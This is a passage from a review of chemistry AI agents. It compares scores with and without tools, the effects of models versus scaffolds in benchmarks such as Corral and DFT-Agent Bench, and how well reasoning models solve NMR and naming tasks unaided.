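| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
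|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 90.7 | 91.4 | 85.4 |
| Tool-calling format, no tools | 86.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| Tools that return a placeholder | 48.8 | 50.9 | 30.6 |
| Working tools | 76.6 | 75.8 | 52.1 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the format lowered the score by about 4 points and the calling procedure lowered it by another 38. The working calculator then raised it by 28, leaving a net loss of about 14 points. On the general-knowledge questions, where the tools searched through supplied text, none of the three models had a net loss of more than 2.5 points.

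The calculator made up only part of the loss because it mostly helped on problems that the models could already solve. GPT-4.1-mini answered 780 problems correctly with the working calculator but not with the placeholder. The model also solved 744 of these (95%) by normal reasoning.

The net loss is more reliable than its division into parts. A model that calls the calculator and receives a placeholder may do worse than one that never calls it, so the third condition probably overstates both the harm done by the procedure and the benefit of the calculator. The effect also seems more general than Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest. They present it as arising when a question contains distracting text, which they added to most of their problems, but GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points on the original problems without distractions, more than its average loss.

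Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran a similar control that included chemistry in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. In the control condition, every tool returned "no information". The chemistry questions asked for molecular properties that a standard program can compute, such as the number of non-hydrogen atoms.

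On these questions, the models got 46–57% right by plain reasoning, 33–51% in the loop with uninformative tools, and 75–100% with working tools. Every model scored 6 to 13 points lower with the uninformative tools than by plain reasoning, so the loop itself lowered accuracy in chemistry too. The gain from working tools was many times larger than this loss, because one correct call was enough to answer the question.

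The result was different for questions about financial tables, where the tools could fetch rows and do sums but the model had to combine the results. All six models scored lower with working tools than by reasoning alone, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 55% to 22%. Most of the models also scored lower with tools on mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues found the same division between tasks in chemistry, and this experiment shows it with the same models and a nearly identical loop.

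The hypothesis about confusing output also has some support. On a set of questions about written music, a tool that counted bars was right 99% of the time and improved the models' answers. A tool that identified the key was right only 63% of the time, and access to it lowered scores by 4 to 10 points.

### The fit between tools and task

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, offers a general explanation for results like these. It introduced Corral, a testing framework with environments for molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy, and compared ReAct with a scaffold in which the model makes its tool calls in a fixed, structured format. The choice of scaffold made little difference. Success depended much more on how well the available tools matched the task.

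The study measured how well the tools fit the task using embedding similarity. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Comparing the embeddings of the tools and the task gives a score for how closely they are related. The abstract gives no figures for the size of the effect and refers only to "state-of-the-art models". A later study with Corral, by Ríos-García and colleagues, used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

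How well the tools fit the task explains much of the pattern in ChemToolAgent's results. The agent used a purpose-built tool for retrosynthesis questions, but it had none for exam questions and used general tools such as Python and web search instead. The abstract also reports that a scaffold can add overhead without benefit when the model already knows enough, which is consistent with the losses on MMLU-Chemistry.

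A close match between tool and task does not guarantee a good result, however. ChemToolAgent's retrosynthesis tool fits its task as well as any tool could, yet the agent got only 42% right. The result also depends on how often the tool is correct, which embedding similarity does not measure.

### Results with models from 2026

Several teams have since compared newer models with and without tools, mostly on specialised work. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of natural waters for *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*. Answering them requires a numerical simulation with PHREEQC, a standard program in the field. The agent had to write the input, run the program and find the right number in the output.

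| Model | Correct without simulator (%) | Correct with simulator (%) | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 83.5 | 97 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 84.0 | 104 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 72.5 | 110 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 54.0 | 77 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 62 | 32 |

Longer reasoning could not replace the simulator. When the team asked the models to reason step by step without it, the models' scores changed by −4 to +8 points.

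The last two columns count the questions that each model got right only with the simulator and only without it. They make it possible to work out when tools will help. If a is the share of questions a model gets right without tools, g the share of its wrong answers that tools correct, and l the share of its right answers that it loses, then

Change in score = (1 − a) × g − a × l

With tools, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 97 of the 116 questions (84%) it had got wrong without them, but it missed 14 of the 84 (17%) it had got right. At those rates, tools would raise the score of any model that got less than about 83% right without them and lower the score of any model above that. GPT-5.1 fixed 51% of its wrong answers and lost 41% of its right ones, so its break-even point is about 55%.

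The formula helps explain the split in ChemToolAgent's results. On retrosynthesis, GPT-4o had no correct answers without tools, so adding them could not lower its score. On MMLU-Chemistry it started at 80.5%, so even a modest rate of loss meant many lost answers. Its score also fell on GPQA-Chemistry, where it started at 40.5%, so a high starting score doesn't fully explain the losses. The tools must have corrected few of its many wrong answers on that benchmark.

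Opus's lost answers look like the result of the agent's ordinary error rate. With the simulator, it correctly answered 83% of the questions it had previously got right and 84% of those it had previously got wrong. Some of the original correct answers were also probably lucky guesses, since each question had four options. This explanation is simpler than that of Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, who interpret the lost answers as evidence that tools take away some of what a model could do before.

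The simulator clearly lowered the score in only one case, and the cause was how the scaffold returned its output. Gemini 3 Flash scored at most 40.5% without the simulator. With it, the model scored 23.5% when the tool returned an outline of the output and the model had to request the sections it wanted. It ran out of steps and gave no answer to 150 of the 200 questions. When the tool returned the output directly, shortened if it was very long, the score rose to 47.0%.

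The broadest comparison is *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,078 research tasks with and without 75 chemistry tools. All 14 did better with tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 without tools and from 0.30 to 0.55 with them. A small part of the gain is automatic, because 70 of the tasks give no credit unless the agent runs an experiment or simulation. For GLM-5.3, the best model, these tasks account for less than a tenth of the gain.

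In this test, tools more than doubled the gap between the best and worst models, whereas on forward synthesis they had nearly eliminated the gap between GPT-4o and Claude. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Most models in Crucible averaged more than ten tool calls per task and had to choose methods and judge results, which gave better models more opportunities to outperform weaker ones.

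Models' scores converge when a tool supplies something close to the final answer, as *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026) shows for the chemistry of smell. One task involved matching molecules to the receptors that detect them. DeepSeek, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5 scored between 14% and 44% without tool evidence, and all four scored exactly 55.9% with it, probably because they adopted the tool's answers. Gemini scored only 45.5% with tool evidence, perhaps because it relied less on the tool.

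Even within one specialised task, some tools matter much more than others. *ReTRACE* (2026) describes a retrosynthesis agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. When the tool that suggests individual reaction steps was removed, the share of targets with an acceptable top-ranked route fell from about 70% to 42%. Removing the tools that analyse molecular structure had no statistically significant effect. Perhaps the model could read structures well enough by itself, but it still benefited from a program trained on reaction data.

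None of these 2026 comparisons uses ordinary chemistry exam questions, so the evidence that tools lower scores on such questions still comes mainly from two models released in 2024. Newer models may lose fewer points when they use tools. The evidence for large gains on specialised tasks is much stronger, because those gains have appeared with more than a dozen models and in several branches of chemistry.

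## When model and scaffold are varied separately, which matters more?

In the largest chemistry study to vary the two separately, the underlying model mattered far more than the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds and attributed only 1.5% of the variation in success to the scaffold. That figure is less general than it looks, because the two scaffolds were similar and the three models were very different. Studies with a wider range of scaffolds have found that the scaffold matters about as much as the model. The 1.5% also doesn't measure how much tools contribute, since all the agents had the same ones.

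### The Corral experiments

Ríos-García and colleagues worked with Corral, the framework behind the 2025 abstract on the fit between tools and tasks. They built test environments in eight domains, each with a task description, a set of tools and a scoring function. The domains fall into three groups:

- Workflow tasks have a known procedure that the agent must carry out correctly. They cover molecular simulation, placing a molecule on a model of a catalyst surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating an atomic force microscope (which maps a surface with a very fine tip).
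- Retrosynthesis requires a search through many possible routes, with limits on cost and on the number of steps.
- Hypothesis-driven tasks ask the agent to work out something hidden from evidence that it chooses to collect. They cover structure elucidation, identifying dissolved metal ions by adding reagents, and inferring a network of resistors from electrical measurements.

Most domains had several levels of difficulty, which the team calls scopes. The easiest ion task, for example, had three to five candidate ions, and the hardest had 15 or more.

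The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scaffolds were the same two kinds as in the 2025 abstract: ReAct, implemented here as a single stream of tagged text, and structured tool calling, in which the model provider's interface extracts the tool's name and inputs. The tools, task prompts and limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task were the same for every model and scaffold. The team collected more than 25,000 runs.

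The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for five domains at their easiest scope. The last row is the plain average over all 17 combinations of domain and scope.

| | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling | GPT-OSS, ReAct | GPT-OSS, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst surface | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Property prediction | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
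| Retrosynthesis | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Ion identification | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Structure elucidation | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

On the hypothesis-driven tasks, Claude was well ahead with either scaffold. The other two models almost never solved a structure, although they could request the same spectra and run the same checks. On the workflow tasks and retrosynthesis, the models were much closer, except that GPT-OSS failed almost completely in the ReAct scaffold.

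### From test scores to variance shares

To explain these differences, Ríos-García and colleagues first measured the models' abilities separately from the agents' performance. For each domain, they wrote between about 20 and just over 100 questions on the facts an agent needs, and another 20 to 25 on the reasoning. All three models answered every question.

The team analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. The probability of a correct answer is

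P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for a question with a = 1 and 88% for one with a = 2.

The team estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning separately in each domain, so Claude has one reasoning score for ion identification and another for retrosynthesis. The gap in reasoning between the best and worst models was widest in ion identification, at more than 5.3 standard units. The gap in knowledge was narrowest, at 0.62 units, in property prediction, a topic that is common in training data.

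The second stage was a regression that used these abilities to predict how often agents succeeded at the tasks themselves. In words, the version the team chose is

log-odds of success = baseline + (knowledge ability × slope) + (reasoning ability × slope) + scaffold + detail of the tool descriptions + whole task or subtask + domain and scope + individual task

In the regression, the two slopes could differ between combinations of domain and scope, so reasoning ability could matter more for identifying ions than for building a surface. The scaffold had the same effect in every combination. Of the eight versions of the regression the team compared, this one best predicted results left out of the fit.

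A term's variance share is the amount it varies across the data, as a fraction of the total for all terms. The shares were:

| Source of variation | Share of explained variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4 |
| Domain and scope | 30.1 |
| Scaffold | 1.5 |
| Detail of the tool descriptions | 0.1 |

Most of the remainder reflects differences between individual tasks. In all eight versions of the regression, the scaffold, the tool descriptions and the distinction between tasks and subtasks together accounted for less than 4%, even when the scaffold's effect was allowed to vary by domain or scope.

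The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to "the base model", but in the analysis that figure is the share for measured reasoning ability alone. Knowledge and reasoning together account for 45.2%, according to the appendix. Even that share doesn't come only from differences between models, because the team estimated ability separately in each domain, so a domain in which all three models reason poorly also adds to it.

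### How much the shares depend on what was compared

A more serious gap in the regression is that none of its eight versions has a term for a scaffold that suits one model better than another, yet the scores show a large effect of this kind. Switching from ReAct to structured tool calling raised GPT-OSS's average from 0.04 to 0.32, while Claude and GPT-4o lost a few points. This moved GPT-OSS from last place to ahead of GPT-4o.

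The likely cause is formatting. GPT-OSS produced malformed output in 41% of its runs, against 0.5% for Claude, and one of the most common faults was a missing closing tag in the ReAct text. GPT-3.5 had similar formatting problems in the Coscientist tests. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately did not repair these faults, so that every model ran in the same minimal scaffold. A few lines of code asking the model to correct its output might have recovered much of the loss.

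Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents for medical work, use a simpler calculation that gives this interaction a share of its own. They split each average score into four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the scaffold + interaction of that model with that scaffold

They then square each effect and add up the squares over all the pairs. (Their full version also separates out variation between repeated runs.) Applying this to the six averages in the last row of the Corral table gives the following shares, in percent:

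| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-OSS | 3 | 42 | 55 |

These shares leave out the differences between tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the 41.4% from the regression, and the interaction column includes some chance variation. But they depend so much on which models are compared that they are weak evidence about models and scaffolds in general. The runs and the two scaffolds are the same in every row, yet leaving out Claude lowers the model's share from 77% to 3% because the two remaining models happened to have similar averages.

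The scaffolds tested, ReAct and structured tool calling, are both plain loops that differ mainly in how the model writes down its actions. The team acknowledges as a limitation that it did not test scaffolds that plan ahead, summarise earlier work or divide a task among several agents. The comparison is therefore too narrow to support the abstract's claim that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' failures.

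The study also cannot show whether capability comes from the tools, because it has no tool-free scores to compare with its six combinations of model and scaffold. Any contribution from the tools is included in the overall level of success or in the share attributed to domain and scope. For example, an agent could not have operated the microscope at all without tools, and the harder scopes in that domain lacked a tool for optimising images. Any resulting loss appears in the regression as an effect of scope.

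### Giving an agent part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether much stronger help from outside the model would prevent failures. They took tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and saved both successful and failed runs. They then started new runs with part of a saved run already in the agent's history, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The program repeated every tool call from the saved part, so the agent continued from a real intermediate state. They ran 15 trials per task in each condition.

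In property prediction, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above its usual level. In structure elucidation, ion identification and retrosynthesis, success improved only when the agent received nearly the whole run. The late steps of a failed run reduced success to 12% or less in structure elucidation and ion identification. In property prediction, agents still succeeded at least 40% of the time after receiving part of a failed run.

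The team regards the replayed steps as an extreme form of scaffolding and concludes that the model is the limiting factor. The result fits that view but has another plausible explanation. The first step in identifying an unknown molecule is usually to request a spectrum, which the agent would probably have done anyway, so replaying that step adds little. The last steps interpret the evidence and come close to giving away the answer. The experiment is good evidence that these agents struggle with interpretation, but weaker evidence that no scaffold could help them with it. A scaffold that required the agent to check every proposed structure against every spectrum, for example, might still help.

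Individual runs support the point about interpretation. In one, Claude worked out a molecular formula and asked a tool for molecules that matched it. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one, but Claude then tested structures of its own choosing and never went back to the list. Ríos-García and colleagues report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs they analysed, although a breakdown in their appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, team member N. M. Anoop Krishnan said such agents are best suited to well-defined tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

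These findings cover models from 2025 or earlier. If newer models interpret evidence better, agents built on them should need less help with hypothesis-driven tasks, but the team has not yet published results for newer models.

### A bare agent against an engineered one

The later *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the opposite choice, using two strong models and two very different agents. It tested the agents on density-functional theory (DFT), a standard way to calculate a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The agents had to prepare the calculations, run them in the program Quantum ESPRESSO and report results such as a crystal's stiffness or electronic structure. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a run scored zero if an automatic check found that the agent had not completed the required calculations.

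The bare agent was a ReAct loop with four general tools for writing files, running commands, reading output and submitting results. The engineered package added purpose-built DFT tools, input file checks, written guidance on methods, a helper agent for calculations that fail to converge, and a final verification step. Because it changed the scaffold and the tools together, their contributions to its gains cannot be separated. Each agent ran on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

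On a fixed set of 100 tasks, the package raised DeepSeek's score from 0.71 to 0.88. Opus with the package also scored 0.88. Liu and colleagues did not rerun the bare agent with Opus on this set, so they compared the result with the best of its earlier attempts, which gave a gain of 0.10. DeepSeek gained 0.09 by the same, stricter comparison. The package thus helped the two models about equally, and with it, the choice between them made no difference to the average score.

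The average doesn't show the large difference on the hardest type of task, calculating an elastic tensor. The tensor is a table of numbers that describes how strongly a crystal resists being stretched, squeezed or sheared in different directions.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Engineered package | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Gain from the package | +0.22 | −0.03 |

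To find an elastic tensor, the agent deforms the crystal slightly in the computer, calculates the resulting stress, repeats this for several deformations and fits the relation

stress = stiffness × strain

where strain is the fractional change in shape. The difficulty is that there are two conventions for the sign of stress. One counts tension as positive, and the other counts compression as positive. Suppose a crystal has a stiffness of 100 gigapascals and the agent stretches it by 1%. The stress is 1 gigapascal of tension. If the agent's code reads that number under the wrong convention, it becomes −1, and the fitted stiffness comes out as −100 gigapascals. A material like that would pull itself further apart when stretched.

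The fitting code DeepSeek wrote for itself systematically produced numbers of the right size but the wrong sign. The package has a fixed procedure for the deformations, and DeepSeek's score more than doubled with it. Opus wrote correct code without help, so there was no such error to prevent, and the small drop in its score with the package is within the noise. Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot prove which component solved the problem because they changed everything in the package at once.

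Taking Opus as the stronger model, the interaction is −0.03 − 0.22 = −0.25. The package and the better model partly substituted for each other, apparently because both could get the sign right. But the package was far from a full substitute, since Opus in the bare agent still beat DeepSeek with the package by 0.22. The package also sometimes used up its budget before running all the deformations.

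The package made less difference for most other types of task. The bare agent already scored about 0.9 or more on two of them, leaving little room for improvement. On electronic structure, where the bare agent often missed a standard step for metals, the package added 0.08 with DeepSeek and 0.11 with Opus. Single runs are unreliable here because scores from repeated runs of the same agent on the same electronic-structure task had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

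### Larger scaffold effects outside chemistry

Researchers in other fields have tested many more scaffolds, which they often call harnesses. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven widely used scaffolds on 274 office, software and data tasks. On a 100-point scale, nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. The team traced part of that gap to problems with choosing tools.

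In the same scores, the best and worst of eight models differed by 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the scaffold. This excludes the two smaller models that the team ran on its own machines. So among leading models, the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). This fits the chemistry results, in which GPT-OSS depended heavily on its scaffold and Claude did not. But Yao and colleagues' scaffolds came with their own tools, so the differences between scaffolds partly reflect the tools.

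Other comparisons give similar or larger figures:

- In Wang and colleagues' medical tests, which crossed five models with five scaffolds, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The comparable figure for all three models in the Corral table above is 23%.
- *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software benchmark in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.
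- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it moved from a scaffold built for software work to a general one. This is the same model that barely changed between the two scaffolds in Corral.

A small average share can also hide large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how safely models behave in different scaffolds, reports a very small overall effect of the scaffold across about 60,000 results, but in one combination of model and test the scaffold changed the score by 47.5 points. The scaffold helped in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average.

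More runs do not solve the problem if they all use the same few scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks what it is meant to rank, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For complete agents the reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model's rank often depended on its scaffold. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise only to

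V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) / number of scaffolds]

where V is the variance due to each source. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. Corral's 25,000 runs therefore say a good deal about six particular agents and much less about how the same three models would compare in a new scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, had similar reason for caution. They collected more than 52,000 runs and found that the ranking of four scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark.

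In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because each combination had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The team says that chance variation was about as large.

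Their own benchmark gives a clearer result. The agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The original scaffold's code retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. On one task, all seven models got a perfect score this way. When the team made the models do these steps themselves, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o fell to 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

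## How much chemistry can reasoning models do without tools?

In 2023, developers connected language models to chemistry software largely because the models could not reliably read or write molecular structures. A standard example was converting a systematic name into a structure, which ChemCrow did with a tool. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, can now do much of this work without tools. Their accuracy varies widely between tasks, and on some, a free program from 2011 is still far more accurate.

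Name conversion is one of those tasks. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) asked GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, to convert the systematic names of 9,201 molecules into structures. It wrote a correct SMILES string for 43.7% of them. The free program, OPSIN, converted about 99% of names in its developers' own tests.

Much of GPT-5's shortfall came from the notation. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the team replaced SMILES with their MolJSON format, a plain list of atoms and the bonds between them. So in about a quarter of cases, GPT-5 had probably worked out the right molecule but failed to write it as SMILES.

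### ChemIQ and the effect of reasoning

The same Oxford researchers had earlier tested a wider range of skills. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 computer-generated questions about organic molecules. The eight question types range from counting carbon atoms to working out a structure from NMR data. All require a short written answer, so guessing rarely works.

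Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) answered 50–57% of the questions correctly at their highest reasoning settings. Three non-reasoning models from the same companies answered 3–7% correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's two models on four of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o (no reasoning) | o3-mini (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
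| Count the bonds between two atoms | 11 | 89 |
| Match up the atoms in two SMILES strings for one molecule | 0 | 52 |
| Write a systematic name | 0 | 29 |
| Predict the product of a simple reaction | 18 | 56 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gain comes from reasoning itself. Varying a single model's reasoning budget isolates that effect. The budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may write before it answers. Changing it does not alter the model's weights, so the model's knowledge of chemistry stays the same. Apart from chance variation, any change in the score must come from the extra reasoning.

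The effect was large. Gemini's score on NMR questions about small molecules ranged from 33% to 94% as the team varied its budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens. On naming, o3-mini scored 10% at its low setting, 18% at medium and 29% at high. Gemini stopped improving at its three highest budgets, where it did not use the additional tokens. Other language models would not necessarily improve by writing more, because reasoning models are specially trained to use intermediate steps.

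Formatting affected scores here, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the Coscientist tests. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the requested answer format, and its score rose from 24% to 50% when the team wrote a program to extract its answers from the surrounding text.

The three reasoning models correctly named 29–44% of 100 drug-like molecules, a task on which earlier general-purpose models had scored close to zero. A name counted as correct if OPSIN could convert it back into the original molecule. Many of the errors involved fused rings, which share a bond. o3-mini numbered the positions on a single ring correctly at least 80% of the time, but on two fused rings only about 20% of the time.

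A model can score well without working out the whole structure. One molecule has many valid SMILES strings, and o3-mini's performance at counting the bonds between two atoms fell by about 40% when it was given a random string instead of the standard one. The standard string always began at one of the two atoms, so the model could get much of the answer by counting along the text.

### From a spectrum to a structure

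In the hardest ChemIQ questions, the model had to work out a molecule's structure from its molecular formula and simulated NMR data. On 46 small molecules, with up to 10 non-hydrogen atoms, the reasoning models scored 73–94% and the non-reasoning models 20–30%. The team had chosen 23 of these molecules because a specialised neural network had failed to rank the right structure first. Gemini scored 94%, so it solved at least 20 of those 23.

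Larger molecules were much harder. Gemini, again the best model, solved 10 of 50 drug-like molecules, even though these questions also included two-dimensional (2D) NMR spectra, which show which atoms are close to each other in the structure. The largest molecule it solved, C19H19N3O3, had 25 atoms other than hydrogen.

The formula alone gives the number of rings and double bonds, because each one leaves the molecule with two fewer hydrogens than an open chain of single bonds would have:

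(2 × carbons + 2 + nitrogens − hydrogens) / 2 = (38 + 2 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 12

According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini began with this number, then used the hydrogen signals to identify two benzene rings and a three-carbon propyl chain. Each benzene ring counts as one ring and three double bonds, so the two account for 8 of the 12. Three carbon signals, at 169.1, 161.4 and 152.5 parts per million (ppm), are typical of carbon–oxygen double bonds, which would account for three more and leave one for another ring.

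One of the 2D spectra links hydrogens to carbons that are usually two or three bonds away, and it contains the decisive evidence:

- The propyl hydrogens nearest the rest of the molecule link to the carbons at 161.4 and 152.5.
- The hydrogens of a separate CH2 group link to the carbons at 152.5 and 169.1.
- A hydrogen on one of the benzene rings links to the carbon at 161.4.

The carbon at 152.5 therefore sits between two nitrogens, one attached to the propyl chain and the other to the CH2 group. The carbon at 161.4 connects the first nitrogen to the benzene ring, and the second nitrogen is attached to the same benzene ring, which completes the missing ring. The CH2 group leads to the last carbon–oxygen double bond, then the third nitrogen and the other benzene ring. Gemini tried several wrong central rings before reaching this structure, which it correctly wrote as `CCCN1C(=O)c2ccccc2N(CC(=O)Nc3ccccc3)C1=O`.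 Google does not release the full reasoning, so the summary of its reasoning may not describe exactly how Gemini got there.

Simulated spectra lack the noise and impurities of real ones. *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real data for 530 molecules, collected from recent papers. The table shows results for models that received all the data at once. The last column is the share of chemically valid answers that had the right molecular formula.

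| Model | Correct structure (%) | Right formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 20.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 5.7 | 16.0 |

Reasoning again made a large difference, more than tripling DeepSeek's score. GPT-5.2's result looks like that of a model running without reasoning, so it may reflect the settings more than the model's ability.

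### Claude against desktop NMR software

Chemists more often work in the other direction, predicting the spectrum of the molecule they expect to have made and comparing it with the measured one. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 on this task with ChemDraw and MestReNova, two programs that most chemists already have. Kamber is a chemist at Anthropic, which develops Claude, so this is a company's test of its own model.

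The test covered 20 compounds from four structural families. They came from preprints posted after the end of the models' training data, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), so Claude is unlikely to have memorised their spectra. Kamber also fixed the list of compounds before running any predictions. The main results were:

- **Hydrogen signals:** Claude's predicted positions were off by 0.079 ppm on average, the smallest error of any system in the test. MestReNova's figure covers only 267 of the 401 hydrogens, so the two are not directly comparable.
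- **Carbon signals:** Claude's average error was 1.37 ppm and MestReNova's was 1.48 ppm, which is practically a tie. Both are larger than the 1 ppm that the study uses as its tolerance.
- **Line spacings:** Neighbouring atoms split a hydrogen signal into several lines, and the spacing between them gives clues to the structure. Claude's average error was about 0.5 hertz, against 1.9–2.0 hertz for the two programs. This comparison rests on only 33 measured spacings.

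The study is good evidence that Claude can match ChemDraw and MestReNova, the software on a typical chemist's computer, at least for these four families. But it did not compare Claude with quantum-mechanical calculations or neural networks trained on measured spectra, which can be more accurate than either program.

Kamber also asked Claude to work out 15 other structures from one-dimensional NMR spectra and an exact mass. Claude had three attempts at each and could offer up to three candidates per attempt. It succeeded on all 24 attempts at the eight simpler structures. For the seven more complex ones, Kamber also supplied the structure of the starting material, and Claude succeeded on 18 of 21 attempts.

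The starting material is a substantial hint, because much of it usually remains in the product. Anthropic reports that without it, Claude could keep reasoning about the hardest molecules without settling on an answer. A chemist checking the product of a known reaction has this information, so the test is realistic for that purpose, but it shows fully unaided success on only 8 of the 15 molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.5% of the MolQuest molecules, and it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the newer model and how much from easier targets.

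### ether0: training a model on chemistry

Claude and Gemini learned chemistry as part of very broad training. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) instead made ether0 by training a general model with 24 billion parameters on 640,730 chemistry problems (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). ether0 reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or a reaction.

The main method was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

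Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely in future. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Early failure was a real risk, because even DeepSeek R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. The team therefore began by training the model on 14,021 examples of reasoning adapted from R1, including some that ended in wrong answers, and then trained separate specialists before merging them.

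Chemistry software and predictive models did much of the checking:

| Task | What checks the answer |
|---|---|
| Turn a name into a structure | Code that compares the answer with the known structure |
| Change a molecule's solubility | A neural network that predicts solubility |
| Retrosynthesis | A list of purchasable molecules and a neural network that predicts reaction products |
| Properties such as toxicity and scent | The answer key to a multiple-choice question |

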